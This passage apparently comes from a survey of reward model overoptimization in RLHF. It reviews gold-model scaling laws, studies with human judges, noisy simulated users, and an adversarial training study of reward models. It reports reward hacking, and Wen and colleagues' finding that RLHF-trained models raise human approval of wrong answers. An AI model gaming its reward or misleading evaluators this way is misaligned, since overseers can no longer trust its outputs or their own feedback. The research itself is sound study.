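In practice, developers can collect new labels during training and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for this. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

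$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Two rounds would give 69 percent more gain than one at the distance where a single round would peak. This figure comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and the calculation can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a less encouraging case, with an expert model as the gold standard. When a proxy learned only the expert's numerical scores, each update brought it back into agreement with the expert, but overoptimization began again within 200 training steps every time.

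### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. If an output's proxy score is $x$ points above average, its expected gold score is above average by

$$x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

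If the gold score and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy score is also a gain in the gold score. The other half comes from picking outputs whose errors happen to raise the proxy score. The gold score would rise less than the proxy score, but it would never fall.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy learned to score them higher. Optimization then produces answers much longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps or even makes them worse. If this explanation is right, $\beta$ mostly measures how much accuracy the proxy loses on unfamiliar outputs, and a smaller $\beta$ for larger proxies means that they lose less. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

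### The gap it measures and the gap it leaves out

The design isolates the difference between a proxy and the source of its labels. With human raters, scores might also fall because the raters got tired or because different raters judged the final outputs. A fixed gold model rules out both, so if the proxy score rises and the gold score falls, the proxy has failed to reproduce the gold model's scoring on those outputs. Researchers can then vary only the proxy's size or its data and measure how the failure changes.

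The experiment leaves out the difference between the labels and what people want, because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth, including any mistakes. Human raters can choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A gold model that copied those raters perfectly would give the trick a high score, and a proxy that also copied them perfectly would show no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

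"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also warns that its results might not carry over to people because reward models are correlated with one another. All of its reward models use the GPT-3 architecture. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident-sounding answers, for example, the gold score rises when the generator sounds more confident, and the experiment records an improvement.

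Errors that the gold model shares with the proxy can make optimization look safer than it is. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: what people want, with variance 1; errors the gold model shares, with variance 0.5; and the proxy's own errors, also with variance 0.5. If optimization raises the proxy score by 2 points, people get 1 point of real improvement, but the gold score rises by 1.5 because it includes the shared errors. The measured shortfall is therefore 0.5 points, when the real one is 1. How many errors reward models actually share is an empirical question, discussed further in the comparison of different simulated users.

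### The same design with newer models

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses AlpacaRM as the gold model. AlpacaRM is part of the AlpacaFarm simulator and was trained on human preferences. The proxies have 44 million parameters and are trained on 10,000 to 80,000 labeled pairs, with four random seeds per condition and deliberate label noise in some runs. The researchers then apply best-of-n to 800 prompts, each with 12,600 pre-generated answers.

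The gold score rose and then fell in some of these runs. In others it fell from the start, and in a few it fell or stayed flat at first and improved only at large $n$. The rise and fall was clearer with less training data. With more data, the gold score sometimes fell immediately, which doesn't match the earlier finding that more data brings better gold scores. The best-of-n formula can describe all of these shapes if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be negative, but then it no longer predicts an initial improvement.

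Khalaf and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the single peak. They rank outputs by proxy score and write $u$ for an output's percentile, between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples has percentile $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$, so the average true reward is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du,$$

where $r(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$. In their toy example, $r(u)$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so outputs around the 92nd percentile are the best and those with the very highest proxy scores are bad. The average then peaks at 12 or 13 samples.

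Their theorem says that $f$ either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. That is too general. With $r(u) = u - u^{10} + u^{100}$, the average is

$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+10} + \frac{n}{n+100}.$$

It rises to 0.55 at $n = 4$, falls to 0.45 around $n = 26$, then climbs towards 1. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if $r(u)$ itself has only one peak. Whether the true reward has that shape depends on the proxy and on whoever defines the truth, so mathematics alone doesn't guarantee that people's judgments would rise and fall only once.

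*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) takes more precautions over the choice of gold model. It uses two, both from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and has judges from an unrelated model family check their verdicts. The gold models correlate at 0.925 on a set of reference outputs, so the choice between them matters little on ordinary text. But models from one series may well make the same errors. They may also share errors with the proxies, because one gold model is built on Qwen and the other on Llama, and two of the three proxy families are also Qwen and Llama. The outside judges are therefore the more informative check, although they are language models too.

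The gold score also rises and then falls with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent.

### Have the formulas held up?

A rise and fall in the score is easier to reproduce than a formula for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested the reinforcement learning law on DPO, IPO and SLiC, three related methods that use no separate proxy. They trained generators of three sizes on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. Instead of a gold score, they used the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the generator's summary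 to the one in the dataset.

Performance again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose constraint, the best results often came after only a quarter of the training data. The law fitted these win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-n law, did about equally well, so these win rates aren't enough to choose between the two laws. Both formulas eventually fall without limit, but a win rate can't go below zero, so the fit can only hold over part of the range.

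Unlike the gold model in the original experiment, GPT-4 didn't supply the training labels, so a falling win rate can reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the labels as well as a failure to learn from them. The result is broader evidence for the pattern, but it doesn't isolate the failure to learn as cleanly as an experiment with a gold model does.

The smallest generator, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimized almost at once, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, was less prone to it. Generator size made little difference in the original experiment, but in DPO the generator is also an implicit reward model, so its size is also the proxy's size. The explanation for the decline is also similar. The training pairs cover a tiny part of all possible texts, and DPO's loss does little to constrain how the generator treats the rest. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers,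 where the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. A generator that splits its output evenly between those two has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged.

Their results also suggest that an ordinary accuracy test may be a poor guide to what happens under optimization. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward model had little or no relation to the win rate. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss are equally robust, whatever their size and data.

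The original experiment left open how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters (Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward) and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. This peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40 percent over that range.

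For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peaks and $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form is uncertain there. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The researchers also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset therefore covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000, so the curve shows the combined effect of more comparisons and more varied prompts.

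Aouad and colleagues didn't refit the formulas with $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but they do explain the early rise. If gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ outputs is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above average for large $n$. The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to $\log n$, so the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is proportional to $d$. They prove that no method can do better than this for a given KL divergence, and that limited data sets a second ceiling:

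$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model's gold scores weren't quite normally distributed on the four prompts examined, but the predicted growth with $M$ still appeared.

The theory, though, predicts a curve that flattens and stays flat instead of falling. Its ideal proxy gives each output the average gold score that the data imply, and optimizing harder against it can never lower the expected gold score. Real proxies do worse because they give high scores to outputs about which their data contain little information. How quickly the gold score then drops depends on how the gold model scores those outputs. For a human user, measuring that part of the curve requires people's judgments of heavily optimized text.

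## Do overoptimization results hold when people do the judging?

Researchers rarely collect people's judgments of heavily optimized text. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization use a synthetic set-up. The main exception is a 2020 study, published two years before Gao and colleagues' laws. Its human raters also found that quality rises and then falls as optimization increases. There is much less human evidence for the more detailed synthetic results.

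### Human and synthetic labels for the same tasks

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compared human and simulated users directly. They trained agents to control simulated robots and to play Atari video games, but withheld the true reward, such as the game score. A contractor watched two clips of an agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned to maximize the reward model's score. In other runs, a simulated user took the contractor's place and always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

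On the eight robotics tasks, a human rater answered 700 queries per task. Depending on the task, these labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. On the seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels per game often did about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer synthetic labels, or about 3,300. Christiano and colleagues suggest human error, differences between contractors and uneven labeling speed as possible reasons for the gap.

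In some tasks, agents learned better from people. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained directly on the game's own reward. For a four-legged robot called Ant, raters were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their labels worked better than the synthetic ones. But in the game Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

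Each result from human labels comes from a single run, while the synthetic curves average three or five runs, so differences on individual games may be due to chance. One of the researchers did the labeling for two of the robotics tasks. The final score was always the task's true reward, so the experiment tests people as a source of labels but not as judges of the finished behavior.

The paper also describes an early case of overoptimization. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The simulated user supplied the labels in that test, so the paper has no matching result for people. A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reported some cases of reward hacking, in which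 an agent exploits flaws in its reward model. Those experiments also used games, where researchers can tell from the score whether the agent played well.

### Raters judge increasingly optimized summaries

Unlike a game, a summary has no score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained generators to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens and had people judge the results. They studied overoptimization in a three-step experiment.

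1. Hired labelers compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters learned from about 47,000 of these comparisons.
2. The researchers optimized several generators against this reward model with PPO, each with a different KL penalty.
3. Labelers compared each generator's summaries with reference summaries that the posts' own writers had supplied.

Labelers judged the summaries to be better after light optimization against the reward model. With further optimization, their judgments fell short of the reward model's predictions, and the summaries got worse. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse.

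People both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the fall can't be an artifact of a gold model. It could come from a change in the labelers' standards, but most batches included comparisons between an unoptimized generator and the references, and the preference between those two stayed roughly constant. The labelers also agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time on a subset of the task, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

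The paper's figures show only roughly where the downturn begins. Against this reward model, penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 put the generator 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from its start. A generator at 250 nats wrote summaries that the researchers describe as long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, although they still gave the rough gist of the post. With a later reward model, 18 nats was still a useful amount of optimization. The final 1.3-billion-parameter generator, trained against that model, was at 18 nats, and labelers preferred its summaries to the references 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a generator ten times its size that had only learned from examples.

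Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 summaries per post, which corresponds to 6.6 nats. When best-of-n and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers found their summaries about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the starting point. Gao and colleagues later found much the same with a gold model, so people's judgments support that part of their work too. Stiennon and colleagues also replaced the reward model with ROUGE, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level, which fits the synthetic finding that a better proxy can be optimized further before quality falls.

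Human judgments also give some evidence of why quality falls. Gao and colleagues suggested that a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it when it no longer helps. In the summarization study, labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other people and the reward model then compared the versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 89 percent of the time, and people preferred it equally often. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 or 66 percent of the time (the paper gives both figures). A generator that exploits this bias will write longer summaries, as the one at 250 nats did.

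Unlike a gold model, human judges also disagree with each other, which limits how precisely anyone can measure such a curve. Labelers comparing two summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter generator agreed 71 percent of the time before optimization and 60 percent (with a standard error of about 6 points) after it. The reward model's agreement with labelers also dropped, from 70 to 62 percent. Some of that drop probably reflects harder comparisons rather than a worse reward model, a problem that a synthetic experiment doesn't have.

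### Two reward models from one set of human labels

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the rigorous way to test robustness is to save snapshots of the generator during training and have crowdworkers compare them. In the experiment they present as a robustness test, they used models instead of crowdworkers. They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained the generator to optimize the score from a first-half reward model (the train score) and used a second-half reward model to compute a test score.

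The models in Bai and colleagues' study ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). In one experiment, they trained generators of every size against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. The train and test scores diverged at higher rewards, which they take as a likely sign that reward models become less robust and easier to exploit there.

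This design is closer to real training than a gold-model experiment in one respect, because all the labels come from people and include their inconsistencies. According to the survey, the researchers and their crowdworkers agreed about 63 percent of the time. But nobody judged the optimized outputs, and the second reward model may share the first one's errors, just as a gold model may share its proxy's. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason.

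A divergence between the train and test scores is also a weaker result than a fall in the test score. The train score can rise faster while the test score is still rising, and when that happens, more training would still improve the score from the second model. The comparison therefore gives some evidence that a reward model overstates progress on human preferences, but it can't show when in training people would start to see a decline.

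The same study found that reward grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, with similar slopes for generators of different sizes. Gao and colleagues use the same distance, $d$, and their best-of-n law also starts as a nearly straight line. But the reward in this study comes from a model, while the law describes the true score, so the similarity isn't human support for the law.

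### When people approve of wrong answers

The raters in the summarization study could check each summary against a short post. Before they saw the post, they also wrote down what they thought the summary meant, which helped expose ambiguous wording. On harder tasks, people may approve an answer because they can't find the mistake, a problem that experiments with a gold model can't reveal. This happened with the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

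Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied it with tasks that have a known answer. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that Stiennon and colleagues used. The researchers applied it to a language model on two datasets, QuALITY for question answering and APPS for programming. They then recruited expert evaluators from universities and from Upwork, a freelancing platform, to judge outputs from before and after training. Because a computer can check the answers automatically, the researchers could compare four quantities:

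- correctness, the share of outputs that are right;
- human approval, the share that people consider right;
- the error rate, the share of human verdicts that are wrong;
- the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people consider right.

If $c$ is correctness, $t$ the share of right outputs that people approve, and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{approval} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f.$$

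Suppose that, both before and after training, half of a model's outputs are right and people approve 80 percent of the right ones. If training raises the share of wrong outputs that people approve from 40 to 60 percent, overall approval rises from 60 to 70 percent, even though the model solves no more tasks. The share of verdicts that are wrong rises from 30 to 40 percent.

Wen and colleagues report that, on both datasets, approval rose out of proportion to correctness and people made more mistakes. They call this pattern "U-Sophistry". They calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise the rate could rise just because training had removed the obvious mistakes and left the ones that were harder to spot, even if the model's wrong answers had not become any more convincing.

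Given this result, human approval could keep rising with more optimization while correctness stays flat or falls, and people would then report no overoptimization. The fall that Stiennon and colleagues observed was in approval. It shows that people notice when summaries get bad enough, but some errors may have gone unnoticed before that point. Nobody can calculate a false positive rate for summaries in the same way, because there is no automatic check of whether a summary is good.

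### "Non-synthetic" tests without people

Dai and colleagues propose a training method that penalizes tokens unlike those in the reward model's training data. Most of their experiments use a gold model with 8 billion parameters. They provide some direct evidence that proxies fail on unfamiliar text, which Gao and colleagues had only suggested. Across three runs, the proxies agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76 percent of pairs when the generator's responses contained only familiar tokens, and on 58 to 62 percent when they contained unfamiliar ones.

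They acknowledge that people are less consistent than a gold model, and add an experiment under the heading "Non-Synthetic Setting". They train three generators, one with ordinary PPO and two with methods meant to prevent overoptimization, and compare versions from steps 79 and 158 of training. The judge is OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which they use to emulate human behavior. No people took part, although they refer to "human evaluation" when they discuss the results.

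The paper describes PPO as improving by step 79 and then declining severely, but the win rates are less dramatic. Against the original generator, PPO won 50.8 percent of comparisons at step 79 and 46.8 percent at step 158. It would take about 16,000 independent comparisons to distinguish 50.8 percent from a tie with reasonable confidence, and about 1,000 for 46.8 percent. The results fit a late decline, but the evidence for an initial improvement is very weak, even with GPT-4o as the judge.

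Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used human judges for part of *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained a generator to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low, to find the first model's weaknesses. An attack succeeded if the first reward model scored the generator's response above another response but the judge preferred the other one. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced a response, judged 50 samples per method. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged responses to 128 prompts.

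The researchers compared these attacks with outputs from ordinary overoptimization. To produce those outputs, they trained a generator for 240 steps, three times as many as gave the best performance. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded according to each judge.

| Reward model | Source of the outputs | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Deliberate attack | 100 | 99 | 99 |
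| Skywork 27B | Overoptimization | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Deliberate attack | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Overoptimization | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| Nemotron 340B | Deliberate attack | 79 | 76 | 82 |
| Nemotron 340B | Overoptimization | 18 | 23 | 19 |

The choice of judge makes a large difference for Llama-Nemotron 70B, which gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle. People confirmed 83 percent of these attacks, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24 percent. Part of the gap may come from a stricter rule for the language models, which had to pick the same response whichever order the two were shown in. Bukharin and colleagues also warn that the attacks may fool a language model judge.

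When people judged the overoptimized outputs, only about a fifth counted as successful attacks. This isn't a win rate, since an attack also fails if the annotators find both responses equally good or if the reward model agrees with them. But it suggests that training for three times too long need not produce text that people clearly reject. In a separate test with a gold model, Bukharin and colleagues found that overoptimized responses were often good apart from quirks such as too much formatting. The drop in quality that people see probably depends on how far the optimization goes, and 240 training steps may be much less optimization than the 250 nats in the summarization study.

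The paper's main claim about training is that generators can improve for two to three times as many steps if the reward model was trained on such attacks. In what the paper calls the real RLHF setting, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and a reward model judged the training curves, and the four annotators had no part in that result.

### Which parts of the curve have human support?

Several of these studies used human labels, but few asked people for the verdict on optimized outputs.

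| Study | Who or what judged the outputs | People among the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | The task's true reward | None |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers, against reference summaries | Hired labelers, at least 21 over the whole project |
| Bai and colleagues, split-data test | A second reward model | None |
| Wen and colleagues | Expert evaluators and an automatic check | Experts from Upwork and universities |
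| Dai and colleagues, "non-synthetic" test | GPT-4o | None |
| Bukharin and colleagues, attacks | Annotators and two language models | Four |
| Bukharin and colleagues, training curves | Two language models and a reward model | None |

Human judgments support both the rise in quality and the later fall as optimization continues, mainly in one study of short summaries. That study's labelers also confirmed that a reward model can end up giving higher scores to summaries people like less. On harder tasks, people probably notice the fall late or miss it, based on the work of Wen and colleagues.

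The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have no such support, because Stiennon and colleagues fitted no formula to their labelers' verdicts and the later studies with human judges didn't measure a curve. The coefficients also depend on the scale of the gold scores, so doubling every score doubles both of them. The location of the peak doesn't change, because it depends only on their ratio, and this makes it the easiest part of the laws to compare with human judgments.

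People could also help to decide between the two laws. If both have the same peak, at distance $d^*$, and $x = d/d^*$, then the gain as a share of its maximum is

$$x\,(2-x) \ \text{ for best-of-n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x\,(1-\log x) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning}.$$

Suppose that at the peak, people prefer the optimized generator to the original 65 percent of the time, and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. At one and a half times the peak distance, the first formula predicts 61 percent and the second 63 percent, and telling them apart would take about 2,000 judgments. At twice the peak distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak, the predictions are 50 and 59 percent, and a little over 100 judgments would be enough. In practice, researchers would need more because they would also have to locate the peak. Even so, the total would be small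 compared with the tens of thousands of comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for training.

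## What changes when the simulated user makes mistakes?

People who compare outputs contradict each other and sometimes themselves, whereas a frozen classifier is consistent. The gold model that Gao and colleagues used labeled every pair without error. Researchers can make a simulated user less reliable by reversing some of its choices at random. In AlpacaFarm, the simulator built by Dubois and colleagues, overoptimization appeared only after they added these random reversals.

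### A judge that was too consistent

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned the language model LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with example answers, then used it to generate pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Sixteen crowdworkers, selected from 34 because they agreed with the researchers more than 70 percent of the time, picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and optimized against it with PPO, best-of-n sampling and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n outputs. They repeated the experiment with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. In both versions, the source of the labels also judged the results by comparing them with answers from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

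With human labels and judges, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. This extends the human evidence from Reddit summaries to a wider range of tasks. With a single GPT-4 prompt in both roles, the win rate kept rising, and the best of 1,024 samples looked much better than PPO. With people, PPO did better, with a win rate of 55 percent compared with 51 percent for best-of-1,024. A team that relied on the single prompt would have optimized for too long and chosen the wrong method.

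GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as another person did, so low agreement wasn't the cause. But GPT-4's annotations were more consistent with each other than people's were. A single annotation differed from the majority of three others from the same source 35 percent of the time for people and 10 percent of the time for the GPT-4 prompt.

They therefore built a less consistent simulated user from 13 annotators. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, with different prompts and examples, and two of the prompts ask for long or short answers. This pool scored 26 percent on the same measure. For training, the researchers also reversed a quarter of its choices at random, which raised the figure to 43 percent. A further test with best-of-n sampling separated the two changes:

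| Simulated user | Win rate as $n$ grows |
|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | Keeps rising |
| 13 annotators | Keeps rising |
| One GPT-4 prompt, 25% of labels flipped | Seems to rise and then fall |
| 13 annotators, 25% of labels flipped | Rises and then falls, most strongly |

The label flips mattered most, and variety among the annotators wasn't enough to produce overoptimization without them. Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent of the labels, and chose 25 because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimization. The resemblance to the human curve is therefore partly a result of that choice. The experiment shows that enough random error can produce overoptimization, but not that a quarter of human labels are random errors. The final simulated user was also less consistent than the crowdworkers.

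### What a flipped label costs

Suppose that a user prefers the first of two answers with probability $p$, and that the experimenters then reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of all choices. The first answer wins in the recorded data with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this is always between 25 and 75 percent. Even a perfect answer wins against gibberish only three times in four. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the largest score gap that such labels can support is $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. Smaller gaps shrink too:

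| True score gap | User prefers the better answer | After 25% flips | Gap in the flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 74.9% | 1.09 |

A Bradley-Terry reward model can't fit the flipped labels exactly, because its score differences add up. If it scores answer A 1.1 points above B, and B 1.1 points above C, it predicts that A beats C 90 percent of the time, but in the flipped labels A wins at most 75 percent of the time.

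Randomly flipping labels also reduces the information they carry. If each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, a label comparing two closely matched answers carries $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ as much information as a clean one, which is a quarter when $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The fraction is even smaller when one answer is clearly better. The 10,000 comparisons in AlpacaFarm therefore gave the reward model no more information than about 2,500 clean ones would have. Dubois and colleagues suspect that human inconsistency contributes to overoptimization in this way, by producing a worse reward model that optimization can then exploit.

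As in the gold-model experiments, the win rate falls only if the proxy also overrates bad outputs. A test with swapped labels suggests that this can happen when the proxy favors long answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, after swapping up to 50 percent of the labels. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels that are half swapped are pure noise, so the preference for long answers can't come from them. In AlpacaFarm, the average answer grew from 278 to 570 characters when the researchers picked the best of 16. Some of that growth may have been welcome, since the crowdworkers also chose the longer answer 62 percent of the time.

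An ordinary accuracy test can miss the damage from swapped labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers was more sensitive. For DeBERTa, it halved when 16 percent of the labels were swapped, and for Gemma-2-2B, when 33 percent were. By the formula above, any gap should halve by the time 25 percent are swapped, so Gemma's score gaps evidently don't follow the label probabilities exactly.

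If the flip rate is known, developers can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that does this by replacing the usual training loss $\mathcal{L}$ with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label as recorded}) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With a flip rate of 25 percent, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.5 and its opposite a weight of −0.5. Averaged over random flips, the weighted loss equals the loss on clean labels. At a flip rate of 50 percent, the denominator in these weights is zero and nothing can be learned. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 percent, below the rate in AlpacaFarm. The correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong.

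### Noise in training and noise in ranking

Random flips do much less harm when the labels are used only to rank finished models. As long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, $p'$ increases with $p$. A method that wins 60 percent of its comparisons drops to 55 percent, and one that wins 55 percent drops to 52.5, so the first stays ahead. Dubois and colleagues therefore left out the flips when they used the simulated annotators for evaluation. With noisy judges, researchers would need about 400 comparisons instead of 100 to distinguish the first method from a tie, but they would reach the same ranking.

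Noise in the training labels can change how methods rank, because some may exploit a bad reward model more than others, as the comparison of PPO with best-of-1,024 suggests.

To see whether the noisy simulator ranks methods correctly, the researchers compared two pipelines. In one, simulated annotators supplied the training labels and judged the results, and in the other people did both. The correlation between the two pipelines' rankings of the methods was 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. That figure includes GPT-4, ChatGPT and other models that the researchers had not trained, so for these only the judges differed. Without them the correlation was 0.94. The published win rates cover six models that the researchers did train, and with six models, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.94. The result is encouraging, but it is based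 on few methods.

One mismatch was between two generators with no preference training. People preferred the one fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, while the simulated annotators preferred the one fine-tuned on 52,000. The other mismatch was between PPO and ChatGPT. People slightly favored PPO, with a win rate of 55 percent to ChatGPT's 53, but in the simulator ChatGPT led by 61 percent to 47. A rank correlation counts this as another swap of neighbors, even though the simulator put the wrong model ahead by 14 points.

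Settings transferred less well than rankings. The best KL penalty was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, which the researchers attribute to a different scale of reward scores. Training on the noisy simulator's labels also produced poor models. In human evaluations, the PPO generator trained on them won 43 percent of comparisons, about the same as the starting generator's 44 percent. PPO reached 50 percent with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55 percent with human labels. So a simulated user with realistic errors is better for studying training methods, but a consistent one is better for training a model that people will use.

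### Six teachers with different faults

Random flips are only one way to be unreliable. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark for agents that learn from preferences between short clips of their own behavior. Its simulated users, which it calls teachers, know the task's true reward $r$ and choose clip $i$ over clip $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(S_i - S_j)}}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^i.$$

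Here $H$ is the number of time steps in a clip. A large $\beta$ makes the teacher pick the better clip almost every time, and $\gamma$ below 1 gives early moments less weight. Five of the teachers each differ from a perfect one in a single respect:

| Teacher | Behavior |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Random ("Stoc") | Picks by the formula with $\beta = 1$, so near-ties are often wrong |
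| Mistaken | Reverses the oracle's choice 10 percent of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips earn too little |
| Indifferent ("Equal") | Rates two clips as equal if their rewards are close |
| Short-sighted ("Myopic") | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$ |

The threshold for the skipping and indifferent teachers is a tenth of what the agent currently earns on average in a clip of that length. The short-sighted teacher gives 65 percent of the weight to the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip.

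Lee and colleagues compared two algorithms on simulated walking and robotic manipulation. PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' method with PPO as its learning algorithm. PEBBLE reuses old experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most environments, and the paper doesn't report that the ranking depended on the teacher. Both algorithms often did poorly with the mistaken and random teachers. But on a difficult task with a four-legged robot, the skipping and indifferent teachers were more useful than the oracle. This may be because the oracle has to pick a winner even between two nearly identical clips, so the reward model learns a trivial difference as if it were a real preference.

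A reversal did appear when Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, used the same teachers to compare PEBBLE with MRN, a later algorithm meant to learn from fewer labels. The figures are average returns for Walker and Quadruped, and success rates in percent for Hammer:

| Teacher | Walker: PEBBLE | Walker: MRN | Quadruped: PEBBLE | Quadruped: MRN | Hammer: PEBBLE | Hammer: MRN |
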